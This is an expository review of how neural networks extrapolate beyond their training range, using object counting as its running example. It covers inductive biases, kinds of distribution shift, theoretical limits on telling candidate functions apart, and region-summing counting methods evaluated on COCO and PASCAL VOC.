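# Models that extrapolate beyond their training range: counting networks, inductive biases and the limits of architecture under distribution shift

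## Extrapolation, inductive bias and the problem of counting

Machine-learning models infer a rule from examples and apply it to new inputs. A model extrapolates when the correct output for a new input lies beyond the values in those examples. Suppose an engineer trains a neural network to count objects, using labelled photographs that contain between 0 and 10 of them, until it makes no errors on new photographs of the same kind. Given a photograph of 18 objects, the network might output 18, 10 or 7. All three are compatible with perfect accuracy up to 10, because no training photograph determines the output for 18.

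Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, measured a larger version of this case. They trained a small vision-language model (a network that takes in an image and produces text) on pictures of Go boards with 0 to 49 black stones scattered among white ones. They also trained it to count up to 99 characters in text, so it already had words for the larger numbers. The model counted correctly on every board with up to 49 black stones and on none with 50 or more. Yet the positions of the stones could still be recovered from inside the network. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the output of the image-processing part, again using only boards with up to 49 black stones, to mark whether each of the board's 361 points held a black stone. The number of points marked as black matched the true count up to 120, the largest they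 tried. The researchers, not the network, added up the marks, so the same internal features that had led to wrong answers gave right ones once somebody supplied the rule that a total is a sum over places.

The training range is the set of values of some variable (a count, a length, a measurement) that occur in the training data, here 0 to 10. Extrapolation is prediction for values outside that range. *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation* (Webb, Dulberg and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test of visual analogies that grades extrapolation by distance from the region the training data cover. On such a scale, counting 11 objects requires less extrapolation than counting 18. Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between the training data and the data a model is used on. Test data that come from a different distribution than the training data are called out-of-distribution,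 or OOD.

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). Mitchell also showed that a learner with no such basis can do no better than memorise. The term is neutral, and whether a bias helps depends on whether it suits the task. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) points out that at least one of the generalizations that fit a given set of examples gets every new case wrong, and a learner that prefers that one is biased too.

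Guan and Loew (2021), in *Understanding the Ability of Deep Neural Networks to Count Connected Components*, ran a pair of experiments in which this is easy to see. First they trained a very simple network to report how many pixels were switched on in a 256 by 256 image, using images with 1,000 to 3,000 such pixels. It went on to count up to 10,000 with an average error of about 0.09%. A network of this kind only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so if all the weights equal one, it counts any number of pixels. Its model class, the set of functions it can represent, contains no curve that levels off after 3,000. (Even so, some 8,000 training images cannot pin down 65,536 weights. The training procedure, which started with all weights near zero, presumably did the rest by pushing them towards a common value.)

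Then they trained larger networks to count separate objects and got the opposite result. One network, trained on images with 3,500 to 5,000 objects, performed well only for the numbers that had occurred in training. Guan and Loew concluded that networks cannot learn to count objects in general, but twelve combinations of four networks and three kinds of image are little evidence for such a broad claim.

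### Where a bias can sit

A bias can rule functions out or merely make them less preferred. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls these restriction biases and soft biases, and explains them with polynomials. If the training points fall on a straight line, a polynomial of high degree, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, can pass through them in many ways, and the resulting curves diverge outside the training range. An engineer can restrict the model to straight lines, or keep the polynomial and add a penalty to the training objective, the sum of γʲwⱼ² over all powers j with γ greater than 1, so that higher powers are penalised more heavily. The penalised polynomial also becomes a straight line, because the line fits the points with the smallest penalty, but it can still bend to fit later data. Wilson prefers soft biases for that reason. Their advantage looks less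 clear for extrapolation, because training data can override a soft bias and may be misleading about what lies outside the training range.

The most familiar source of inductive bias is architecture, the layout of a network's layers and connections. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) lists many others, including the optimisation algorithm, the order of training examples and penalties on large weights. Another source, which the paper does not list, is the feature map, a fixed transformation applied to the input before the learned part of the model. A feature map for counting could replace each photograph with the total area its objects cover.

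The output layer limits which counts a network can report. A classifier with eleven outputs, one for each count from 0 to 10, cannot output 18, whatever its earlier layers contain. A network that outputs a single real number can, though it may not do so when shown 18 objects.

*Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) treats the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, as the most obvious example of a procedural bias, one that steers the search through possible solutions. Chattopadhyay, Vedantam and colleagues (2016) note in *Counting Everyday Objects in Everyday Scenes* that the usual loss for classifiers ignores the order of the numbers. It depends only on the probability the model gave to the right answer, so a guess of 17 for a picture of 18 objects can produce the same loss as a guess of 3. A squared error penalizes the guess of 3 far more.

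The format of the data also builds in assumptions. Pang and colleagues drew each stone 14 pixels wide so that it filled exactly one of the patches into which their network divides an image, giving the network one object per patch. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) counts data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training images, as an inductive bias because somebody has to know which alterations, such as rotating or zooming, are legitimate. The inference procedure, meaning how people or programs use a model after training, is the last source of assumptions. The same network can process a whole picture at once, or piece by piece while an ordinary program keeps the running total.

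### The main types of network

A multilayer perceptron is a stack of fully connected layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer and passes it through a non-linear function. Battaglia and colleagues rate the perceptron's built-in assumptions as very weak because any input can interact with any other. As an example of the drawback, they note that a perceptron that has learnt to compute something about a list of planets may give a different result when the same planets are listed in a different order, and n planets have n! possible orders.

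A convolutional network slides one small set of weights across the image, so it applies the same rule everywhere and combines nearby pixels first. Wilson describes it as a multilayer perceptron with some parameters removed and others shared. Sliding the same weights across the image makes the network equivariant to translation, at least in principle. Equivariance means that transforming the input transforms the output in a known, matching way. For example, when an object moves left, its trace in the layer's output moves left by the same amount. If the output stays the same instead, the network is invariant. Counting requires invariance to translation because moving an object does not change how many there are.

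A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, using the same rule at every step to combine the new item with a hidden state from the previous step. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with a memory cell and learned gates that control what the cell stores, erases and passes on. This helps it keep information over many steps.

A transformer processes all the tokens in its input, such as words or image patches, together. Each layer updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from the others, with weights that depend on the tokens' content. This operation, called attention, does not by itself account for order, so transformers usually add a positional encoding that marks each token's place in the sequence.

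A graph network applies one function to all the nodes and another to all the edges that link them, so it can run on graphs of any size. Similarly, recurrent networks can run on sequences longer than any in training. Neither kind of network is guaranteed to give the right output on larger inputs.

### Three kinds of novelty

A photograph with 18 objects is new to the counting network because the correct count is outside its training range. Test data can also be new in two other ways, and how well a model handles one kind of novelty is weak evidence of how well it handles the others.

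One kind of shift changes how the objects look but keeps the counts within the training range. *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity* (2018) trained a convolutional network to count white circles, then tested it on other shapes. Accuracy was 0.76 on squares and 0.45 on triangles, where the network failed even on counts of 1 to 3. With a smaller change, in which the shapes were still circles but varied more in size, the error stayed very small for counts up to four and rose sharply above that. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, also found networks more robust to distribution shift for small numbers than for large ones. The triangle result suggests that this advantage disappears when the change is large enough.

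The other is a change in the mix of features, or in the correlation between them, when each feature is already familiar from training. In a simple example from *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue in training, but shapes and colours combine freely in testing. A network that has learnt to identify shapes by their colour will fail the test.

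Guan and Loew trained a small convolutional network to count triangles in images that contained 2 to 40 of them, with sizes from 2 to 30 pixels. The network failed on test images whose triangles all measured 25 to 30 pixels, although it had seen triangles of that size in training. It did well only when the average size nearly matched the training average. In training, images with more triangles had more white pixels, and Guan and Loew suspected that a network could be using total area instead of counting. But when they held the total area constant in every image, the networks still failed on new sizes and shapes, so area cannot be the whole explanation. Their test images also contained up to 100 objects, so the tests mixed shifts within the training range with counts outside it.

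Published classifications of distribution shift differ slightly. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, distinguish spurious correlation, low-data drift (some feature values are rare in training and common in testing) and unseen data shift. In their set-up, the unseen feature is one the model should ignore, such as colour when the task is to identify shape. They require at least two values of that feature in training so that the model can learn to ignore it. This does not help with an unseen count of 18, because the output must take a value it has never taken before. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) separates correlation shift from diversity shift, which it defines as patterns unseen in training. Diversity shift would include both a new colour and a new count.

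*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) comes closest to the case of the 18 objects. In its extrapolation tests, the model has to predict a quantity whose value lies outside the training range, such as the size of a large object after training on small and medium ones. Across 17 methods, the models tended to predict values within the training range. A counting network that did the same would report 10 or fewer for the 18 objects.

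### How people count

Several engineered counting methods borrow from how people overcome their own counting limits. Most people can tell how many items there are immediately and without effort when there are no more than about four. The psychologist E. L. Kaufman and colleagues named this subitizing in 1949, from the Latin *subitus* ("sudden"). Each additional item adds 40 to 100 milliseconds to the response time within this range and 250 to 350 milliseconds above it.

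An experiment by Atkinson, Campbell and Francis in 1976 suggests that people spend the extra time looking from one item to the next. They used a flashgun to leave an afterimage of a row of white disks in observers' eyes. An afterimage moves with the eye, so the observers could not look from one disk to the next. They made no errors with one to four disks and consistent errors with five to twelve, although all the disks stayed visible for at least ten seconds.

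People count a larger set one by one, or they split it into a few small groups, take in each group at a glance and add. Ciccione and Dehaene found that people count better when the groups have the same size and pattern. Grouping works because counts are additive, meaning that the count of a whole equals the sum of the counts of its non-overlapping parts. A person can count eighteen objects this way without recognising eighteen at a glance, since each group stays within the familiar range, but they must include every object exactly once. Patients with simultanagnosia, a disorder in which people cannot locate the objects in a scene, enumerate small sets without difficulty, but in larger ones they skip some objects or count the same object several times.

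The phrase "sequential subitizing" has two meanings. Psychologists use it for items that appear one after another. *Simultaneous and sequential subitizing are separate systems, and neither predicts math abilities* (Anobile, Arrighi and Burr, 2019) tested 98 children and 38 adults with dots shown together for a quarter of a second, and with flashes or tones spread over two seconds. The adults' limits averaged 7.0 for dots, 5.9 for flashes and 6.1 for tones, and the children's were about one item lower in each case. These limits exceed the usual four partly because the study placed them at the midpoint of the rise in errors, a method that Anobile and colleagues acknowledge may overestimate them. Among the children, limits for flashes and tones correlated modestly with each other (r = 0.28), but neither correlated significantly with limits for dots. The claim of separate systems rests mostly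 on this result, because the adults showed no significant correlations.

In computer vision, a still image shows all the objects at once, and the sequence is the order in which a network processes its parts. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the term sequential subitizing, or seq-sub, for a network that estimates the count in each cell of a grid, with information passing between the cells, and adds up the estimates. Only the count within each cell has to stay small in seq-sub, whereas the psychologists' limit of five or six flashes applies to the whole series.

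## What training data leave undetermined, and how standard networks fill the gap

The counting network might give many answers for 18 objects, and two of them, 18 and 10, follow from simple rules. The first rule is f(n) = n, the correct count, and the second is g(n) = min(n, 10), which counts correctly up to 10 and answers 10 for anything larger. Another million photographs with 0 to 10 objects would not help an engineer choose between the two rules. Neither would a validation set (labelled examples kept out of training for checking the result) if it also stopped at 10.

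The models that Schott and colleagues tested tended to predict values within their training range. This is closer to g than to f, so g is not just a contrived example.

### Older arguments for bias

For every rule that fits the training data and answers 18 on an unseen input, another answers 7 there and agrees with the first on every other input. A learner that gives all these rules equal weight therefore cannot favour either answer. Mitchell used this reasoning in 1980 to conclude that a learner without bias can only memorise.

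David Wolpert proved in his 1996 no-free-lunch theorem that if every possible assignment of labels to inputs is equally probable, all learning algorithms have the same expected error on inputs outside the training set. For example, suppose the right answer for a new photograph is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 30, whatever the answers for other photographs. Then every guess has a 1 in 31 chance of being right, so no algorithm can do better.

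Few real problems resemble Wolpert's setting, in which a network could not even count 5 objects in a new photograph, because the labels of similar photographs would provide no information about the new one. If we assume that similar inputs have similar labels, the theorem no longer applies, and learning within the training range becomes possible.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a narrower result that holds even under such assumptions. It needs only two candidate functions, both of which can be smooth and simple. Their main example is sin x and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!. Between −π and π, the typical difference between the two is 0.0016, about 0.2% of the typical size of the sine. Between π and 3π, it is about 230. Assuming smoothness rules out neither function. Data from beyond π would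 distinguish them, whereas in Wolpert's setting extra data give no information about the inputs that remain unseen.

### A limit on every test

Aguilar and colleagues call two functions observationally equivalent on a range, within a tolerance ε, if their root-mean-square difference over the training inputs is at most ε. Suppose that one of the two functions generated n training examples, and that each label equals the function's value plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Somebody then uses any procedure they like to decide from these examples which function it was. The procedure will succeed more often for one function than for the other, and its lower success rate is at most

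Φ(t/2), where t = √n · ε/σ,

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The bound concerns the lower rate because a procedure that always answers "sine" is right every time the sine is the true function and wrong every time it is not.

The proof treats the n labels as a single point in n-dimensional space. Under each function, the possible points form a round cloud, and the centres of the two clouds are typically at most √n · ε apart. The best procedure picks the nearer centre. It fails when the noise along the line between the centres exceeds half the distance, so it succeeds with probability Φ(distance/2σ). Averaging over the random choice of inputs cannot raise this probability, because it is concave in the squared distance.

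With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, t is 10 × 0.01/0.2 = 0.5, and Φ(0.25) is about 0.60. No procedure can guarantee better than about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The limit rises slowly with more data because t grows with the square root of n, and it reaches 95% only at about 4,300 examples. For the counting rules f and g, ε is exactly zero on the training range, so the limit stays at 50% for any number of photographs. The bound covers training error, validation error and cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest).

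The bound gives little information when examples are plentiful or noise is low, because Φ(t/2) is then close to 1. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their main synthetic experiments fall into this regime. The experiments therefore don't test the theorem, but they do show how common learners behave when the data could in principle determine the answer, which is arguably more useful in practice.

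### The features choose the continuation

In the sine experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained a perceptron with five hidden layers on 128 noise-free points of sin x between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. When the network received x itself, its average error was 0.3% of the target's average size on the training range and 155.9% beyond it. When it received the pair (sin x, cos x) instead, the error was 0.3% on both ranges. This feature map places every x on a circle, and the training inputs already cover the whole circle, so the new values of x fall where the network has already been trained.

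One of the two features, sin x, is the target function itself, so a linear model only needs to give sin x a weight of 1 and cos x a weight of 0. The experiment shows that two models with equal training error can differ about 500-fold outside the training range, but it doesn't show how to find the right features for an unfamiliar problem. The same features also do harm when they don't match the true function. If that function is the Taylor polynomial, the perceptron that uses them is off by 99.8%.

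Pretrained models show the same dependence. TabPFN, a network trained in advance to make predictions from small tables, had an error of 226.2% with x as its input and 0.1% with the sine and cosine columns, using the same weights. TimesFM, a pretrained time-series forecaster, continued the sine fairly well without those columns (8.9% error). But it also continued the Taylor polynomial as a sine, so its success seems to come from a tendency, learned in pretraining, to repeat curves of this shape.

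A second experiment adds noise and a choice between two plausible laws. The functions x² and 4^(x−1) are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and close in between, but at x = 10 they equal 100 and 262,144. A power law forms a straight line when log y is plotted against log x, and an exponential forms one when log y is plotted against x. Aguilar and colleagues fitted straight lines in both ways to 150 noisy points between x = 1 and x = 2, then measured the errors between x = 2 and x = 10 against each law.

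| Law behind the training data | Line fitted to | Error measured against x² | Error measured against 4^(x−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | log x and log y | 3.2% | 99.8% |
| x² | x and log y | over 9,999% | 13.5% |
| 4^(x−1) | log x and log y | 5.6% | 99.8% |
| 4^(x−1) | x and log y | over 9,999% | 12.8% |

The choice of features determined how the fit continued beyond the training range, and the law that generated the data made almost no difference. An attentive engineer could still have chosen the right features in this case, because they gave errors of about 1% on the training range, compared with about 3% for the wrong ones.

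Good features were not enough for every model. A perceptron given the logarithms of x and y from the power law had an error of 83.3%, hardly better than the 85.1% of a perceptron without them. Unlike the circle, the logarithm does not bring new inputs back into the training range. Log x runs from 0 to 0.69 in training and up to 2.30 in testing, so the model still has to continue a straight line, and this perceptron did not. Aguilar and colleagues therefore treat the feature map, any transformation of the labels and the model class as a joint assumption.

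Nearly correct features can extrapolate poorly even when they fit the training data well. In a test with two periodic inputs, features whose frequency was 10% too low gave a smaller error than the exact ones on the training range (0.004 against 0.008) but an error about 30 times as large outside it. In another test, where four inputs jointly affected the output, using the right features for only some of them led to worse extrapolation than using no special features.

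### Data from just past the boundary

One photograph with 11 objects would rule out g. Aguilar and colleagues generalize this remedy. If two functions diverge by at least r per unit beyond the boundary, a strip of width √3 · ε/r is wide enough for the typical difference inside it to reach ε.

They tested the idea on noisy sine data with four candidate models: one with sine and cosine features, two polynomials and a straight line. Cross-validation on the training range picked the right model in 244 of 300 trials. Errors measured on 100 points in a strip beyond the boundary picked it in all 300, but that strip was as wide as the training range. A follow-up used narrower strips. The one closest to the theoretical minimum width (0.02, against a training range of π) picked the best candidate in only 57% to 69% of trials, and a strip of 0.04 reached 72% at most, below cross-validation. The minimum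 width guarantees that the functions differ, but a test also needs enough points and low enough noise to detect the difference.

Boundary data also distinguish only between candidates that somebody has thought of. The photograph with 11 objects rules out min(n, 10) but is consistent with min(n, 11).

### Tests on scientific problems

Aguilar and colleagues also tried four problems from the natural sciences, and the results support their argument to different degrees.

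The planetary data come closest to real extrapolation. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period to the size of its orbit and the mass of its star. The researchers fitted models to 1,881 planets outside the solar system that orbit within half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and tested them on 481 planets with wider orbits. A straight-line fit to the logarithms had an error of 3.8% and gave exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, close to the theoretical 1.5 and −0.5. A perceptron had an error of 79.0% on the raw values and 60.9% on the logarithms. In a simulated chemical reaction, a linear model whose features were the terms of the true equation had no measurable error, while a perceptron on raw concentrations had an error of 24.4%. Much as in the sine experiment, the linear model's features already contained the form of the answer.

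In the DNA test, small transformers trained on yeast had to distinguish protein-coding stretches from others. With standard positional encodings, they scored about 0.45 on the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Features based on the genetic code, such as its three-letter rhythm, raised this to between 0.72 and 0.75, but they also raised the score on yeast from 0.75 or 0.78 to as much as 0.96. Because the features improved the models overall, this is weaker evidence about extrapolation in particular.

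In the fourth test, a convolutional network learned to recognise tumours in tissue images from three hospitals and was then tested on images from another hospital that stains its samples differently. It scored 0.754 there, and a correction based on the physics of how dyes absorb light raised the score to 0.984. Simply rescaling each image's colours, without using any physics, did equally well (0.987). When a shift changes the appearance of images but the labels are familiar, it may be enough to remove the difference without modelling its cause.

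A further experiment compared architectures on sequences in which each label depended only on its position in a repeating cycle. The networks had to continue the pattern beyond the training length. An encoding with exactly the right period kept the average error at 0.2% or less in a transformer and in two recurrent-style networks, Mamba and S4D. With the standard sinusoidal encoding, all three performed close to chance. Encodings with learnable frequencies could represent the right period, but training usually failed to find it. A transformer with four such frequencies made no errors on the training range but had a 65% error rate beyond it at the longest period. One S4D network with a smaller internal state and no positional encoding also continued the pattern without error, so the right encoding was not strictly necessary.

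A model given the correct features must still learn how they combine. In a benchmark with six periodic inputs that all interact, a perceptron with the exact features explained 70% of the variation outside the training range after 4,096 examples and 99% after 15,625. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of interacting inputs.

### Perceptrons that continue in straight lines

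When the training data don't determine how a function continues beyond their range, a network still produces an output, which researchers can roughly predict for several common designs. Many perceptrons use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction v, so that it equals tv with t growing, each unit in the first layer switches on or off at most once. After the last switch, each of these units outputs either zero or a linear function of t, so the network's output is also linear in t. Deeper ReLU networks eventually become linear along such a path too.

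This argument does not establish how soon the straight line begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove that the slope approaches a constant, which may differ between directions, and that the remaining deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The theorem covers two-layer networks trained with squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised setting where the network is infinitely wide and training takes infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range explained more than 99% of their variation, so the predictions became nearly linear almost immediately.

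A ReLU perceptron will therefore get most curved functions wrong outside its training range. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x² on the range from −3 to 3. The curve has a slope of about 6 near x = 3, so the network continues roughly along 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. One with GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in transformers, gave about 1,100 at x = 200 instead of 40,000.

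Xu and colleagues found that a network extrapolates well when its activation function resembles the target. Periodic activations, for instance, can continue a periodic function. The perceptrons in the logarithm experiment above used tanh units, which level off like sigmoids, so a ReLU perceptron might have done better with features that turn the target into a straight line.

Linear targets are the favourable case. Xu and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU perceptron in the same idealised setting learns a linear function everywhere, given enough data and training inputs that cover every direction from the origin. If an input feature never takes negative values in training, or always has the same value, the guarantee no longer holds, and in their experiments the errors grew much larger. Spurious correlations can also leave directions uncovered. When camels appear only in deserts, for example,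 the training images lack some combinations of features.

Raw pixel values are never negative, so photographs do not meet the condition as they stand. A more basic problem for object counting is that the number of objects is not a linear function of the image, because an additional pixel may start a new object, enlarge an existing one or join two into one. Guan and Loew's simplest network learned to count switched-on pixels, whose number is a linear function of the image.

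### Building in the nonlinear step

Graph networks contain perceptrons and have nevertheless solved problems on graphs much larger than those in training. Xu and colleagues explain this with the search for the shortest path between two points in a network of roads. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds it by repeating one update:

distance to u in at most k steps = the minimum, over all neighbours v of u, of (distance to v in at most k − 1 steps + length of the road from v to u).

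The update consists of an addition, which is linear, and a minimum, which is not. A graph network usually adds up the messages that a node receives from its neighbours. Its perceptrons then have to learn the minimum, which they can approximate only within the training range. If the designer replaces the sum with a minimum, the perceptrons have to learn only the addition, which they can extrapolate correctly. In experiments, networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated better to graphs with new sizes, structures and road lengths, though the change mattered less within the training range.

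The general idea, which Xu and colleagues call linear algorithmic alignment, is to build the nonlinear steps of the right algorithm into the architecture or the features, so that the learned parts need only be linear. Arithmetic units that multiply by adding logarithms follow the same principle. Xu and colleagues offer the idea as a hypothesis and prove it for one simple task, finding the largest number of connections that any node in a graph has. In the same idealised setting, a one-layer network that takes the maximum over all nodes learns this task if all nodes have identical features and the training graphs vary enough. If the training graphs are all rings, every node has two connections, and the network cannot learn from them that the maximum matters.

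Input features can also help a network extrapolate. Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict how bodies move under gravity. With masses and positions as inputs, it had to learn the inverse-square law, and it extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. They then replaced those inputs with the gravitational term for each pair of bodies. The new features contained no extra information, but they left only linear steps to learn, and the errors outside the training range fell.

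The remedy depends on knowing a suitable algorithm or searching through many designs for one. For counting, we know that part of the algorithm is to add the counts of separate regions, so an ordinary sum is suitable here, although it is the wrong choice for shortest paths. The difficult nonlinear part, recognising objects, can then stay inside regions that resemble the training images.

### Networks that drift towards a constant

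Networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, have a different default. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as test data become less like the training data, the outputs tend to move towards a single constant. This constant is close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best answer a model could give without using the input. That solution is the value c that minimises the average training loss, (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ), over the N training labels yᵢ.

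The best constant prediction depends on the loss. If the counts from 0 to 10 are equally common in training, it is their mean, 5, under squared error. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is a probability of 1/11 for each count.

Kang and colleagues tested networks on eight datasets, mostly of images and one of text, with shifts such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs. They measured the size of each shift by training a small classifier to tell the new data from the old. The larger the shift, the closer the networks' outputs were to the constant. The trend held for convolutional networks and transformers and for three different losses. Exceptions include adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

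Their explanation is that each layer responds mainly to a few patterns common in training. An unfamiliar input contains less of these patterns, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The rest of the output comes from the biases, fixed numbers each layer adds whatever the input. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant. They also prove, for a simplified class of ReLU networks, that the signal easily collapses when an input falls outside a narrow set of directions.

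Errors that grow without limit and outputs that drift towards a constant can both occur, because the two research groups moved away from the training data in different ways. Xu and colleagues fix the direction of the input and let its size grow without limit. The theory of Kang and colleagues caps the size of the input at 1, and their experiments change what an image contains, which alters the input's direction. A constant is also a straight line with a slope of zero, so the theorem about straight lines does not rule it out. Rocha and colleagues add that classifiers output probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and that many deep networks contain normalisation layers that bound their internal values. Bounded outputs can't be the whole explanation, though, because the drift towards a constant also appeared in networks with unrestricted outputs.

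Neither result determines what a network will answer for 18 objects. Pixel values have an upper limit, so an image cannot grow indefinitely in magnitude. A photograph with more objects may also contain more of the patterns the network responds to, in which case the signal would not shrink. None of the datasets Kang and colleagues used required a network to count objects.

A classifier with outputs only for 0 to 10 cannot answer 18. Adding outputs for 11 to 30 would not help on its own, because no training photograph has those labels. Training therefore lowers their scores on every example, and the best constant prediction gives them a probability of zero.

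A designer can at least make the default harmless. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward of each possible answer: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, naming any one class earns an average of (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5. As the images became noisier, the predictions moved towards these averages and the system declined more often. A standard classifier under the same rewards never declined, though the two performed about equally well on ordinary images. A counting system built this way still could not answer 18, but it might decline instead of answering 10.

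### Does one perceptron limit the whole model?

Nearly every modern architecture contains perceptrons. Each transformer block ends with one, and graph networks use them to update their nodes. Rocha and colleagues propose a rule for when this matters: an output inherits the limits of every fitted component the model uses to compute it, and of no others. They draw this rule from the stronger claim that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data.

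Their best evidence is that perceptrons succeed where the theory predicts they should. The function |x| consists of two straight pieces, and a ReLU network trained on data that include the corner between them extrapolates both pieces with essentially no error. If failures outside the training range came only from too little data or poor training, we would not expect this success. The data must also include every corner. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth function will not produce the other forty-seven, although it could represent them all.

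The rule is useful for inspecting a design because it directs attention to what each learned part must do on new inputs. But a perceptron on the path need not ruin extrapolation, as Rocha and colleagues themselves say. Every answer from the shortest-path network passes through perceptrons, and it still extrapolates because they only have to add. The perceptron with sine and cosine features is also on the path, and its target is not made of straight pieces. Its error was still only 0.3% far outside the training range of x, because its own inputs stayed on the circle it had seen in training. A perceptron's limits outside its training range matter only when the rest of the model gives it inputs outside that range.

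The stronger claim looks harder to defend. After the stain correction, the tumour classifier scored 0.984 at the new hospital, against 0.996 at its original hospitals, yet nobody would suppose that its fitted layers are equivalent to the biology of cancer. Accuracy is different from exactness, as Rocha and colleagues could reply, but that reply makes "generalizes" mean "is exactly right", a standard that many useful models never meet.

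Small errors can build up when a model combines many fitted results. Suppose a network estimates the number of objects in each of 100 regions and is 0.02 too high every time. If the model adds the raw estimates, the total is too high by 2, but if it first rounds each estimate to the nearest whole number, the total is exact.

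## Counting small regions and adding the results

Rounding each regional estimate to a whole number works only if every region contains whole objects. In a photograph, the line between two regions often runs through a chair or a person, so a method that adds regional counts needs a rule for such cases. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared four ways of counting everyday objects, two of which add regional counts. When an object crosses regions, they count a fraction of it in each.

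### From detection to sequential subitizing

Chattopadhyay and colleagues' detect method uses an object detector, a network that draws boxes around likely objects and gives each box a score. A program discards boxes with low scores and boxes that overlap too much with a higher-scoring one, then counts the rest. The researchers chose the score and overlap thresholds to minimise counting errors, even where this made the boxes less accurate. Their glance method works like the counting network in the example of the 18 objects. A convolutional network processes the whole picture, and a perceptron turns the resulting features into one number.

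Associative subitizing, or aso-sub, divides the picture into a grid of cells, for example 3 by 3. The same perceptron estimates the count in each cell from that cell's features alone, and the program adds the estimates.

For training, each cell needs its own correct answer. If annotators have drawn a box around every object, the target for cell p is

c(p) = Σⱼ area(p ∩ bⱼ) / area(bⱼ),

the sum, over all boxes bⱼ, of the share of each box that lies in the cell. A bus with 70% of its box in one cell and 30% in the next adds 0.7 to one target and 0.3 to the other. Because the cells cover the picture without overlapping, the shares of each box add up to 1, and the targets add up to the number of objects. The shares refer to boxes and not to the objects themselves, so a cell can have a positive target because of the empty corner of a box.

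The estimate for the whole picture is Σ max(0, ĉᵢ), where ĉᵢ is the estimate for cell i. The maximum removes impossible negative counts but introduces a small upward bias. If the estimates for empty cells are −0.1 and +0.1 equally often, the errors would cancel out on average, but with the negative ones set to 0, each empty cell adds an average of 0.05. Rounding each cell would remove this error but also destroy the legitimate fractions, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues round only the total.

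Fractional targets cause another problem when a model looks at one cell at a time. Suppose two photographs are each divided into a top and a bottom cell. In the first, a person spans both cells, and the top cell shows the head and torso. Its target is 0.5 because it contains half of the person's bounding box. In the second, only the person's head and torso are in the picture, and they are in the bottom cell. Its target is 1 because it contains the whole box. Aso-sub has to give nearly the same answer for both cells. If the two cases are equally common, the answer that minimizes squared error is 0.75, which is off by 0.25 in each case.

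The neighbouring cell would distinguish the two photographs, because it contains the legs in only one of them. In seq-sub, LSTMs therefore read the features of all nine cells before the network estimates any counts. They read the cells in two orders, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues call M and Z after the paths they trace through the grid. Both paths keep neighbouring cells close together in the sequence. A separate stack of two LSTMs reads each path forwards and backwards, so the output for any cell can depend on all nine. The network joins the outputs from the two paths and turns them into a count for the cell. The targets and the final sum are the same as in aso-sub.

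### Results on everyday photographs

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the methods on photographs from COCO, which has 80 object categories, and PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 20. Most categories are absent from any given photograph, so a model that always answers 0 has a low average error. The errors below therefore cover only the categories present in each photograph. They are root-mean-square errors, which give large mistakes extra weight, averaged over the categories.

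| Method | COCO | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 2.78 | 1.92 |
| Glance | 2.25 | 1.83 |
| Aso-sub | 2.08 | 1.65 |
| Seq-sub | 1.96 | 1.65 |

On COCO, always answering 1 gives an error of 2.39 on this measure. The detector did worse, even with thresholds tuned for counting, and glance did only slightly better.

Seq-sub clearly outperformed aso-sub on COCO but had no significant advantage on PASCAL. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suspect that PASCAL is too small and its scenes too simple for context to help. PASCAL photographs contain about two annotated objects on average, compared with about seven in COCO.

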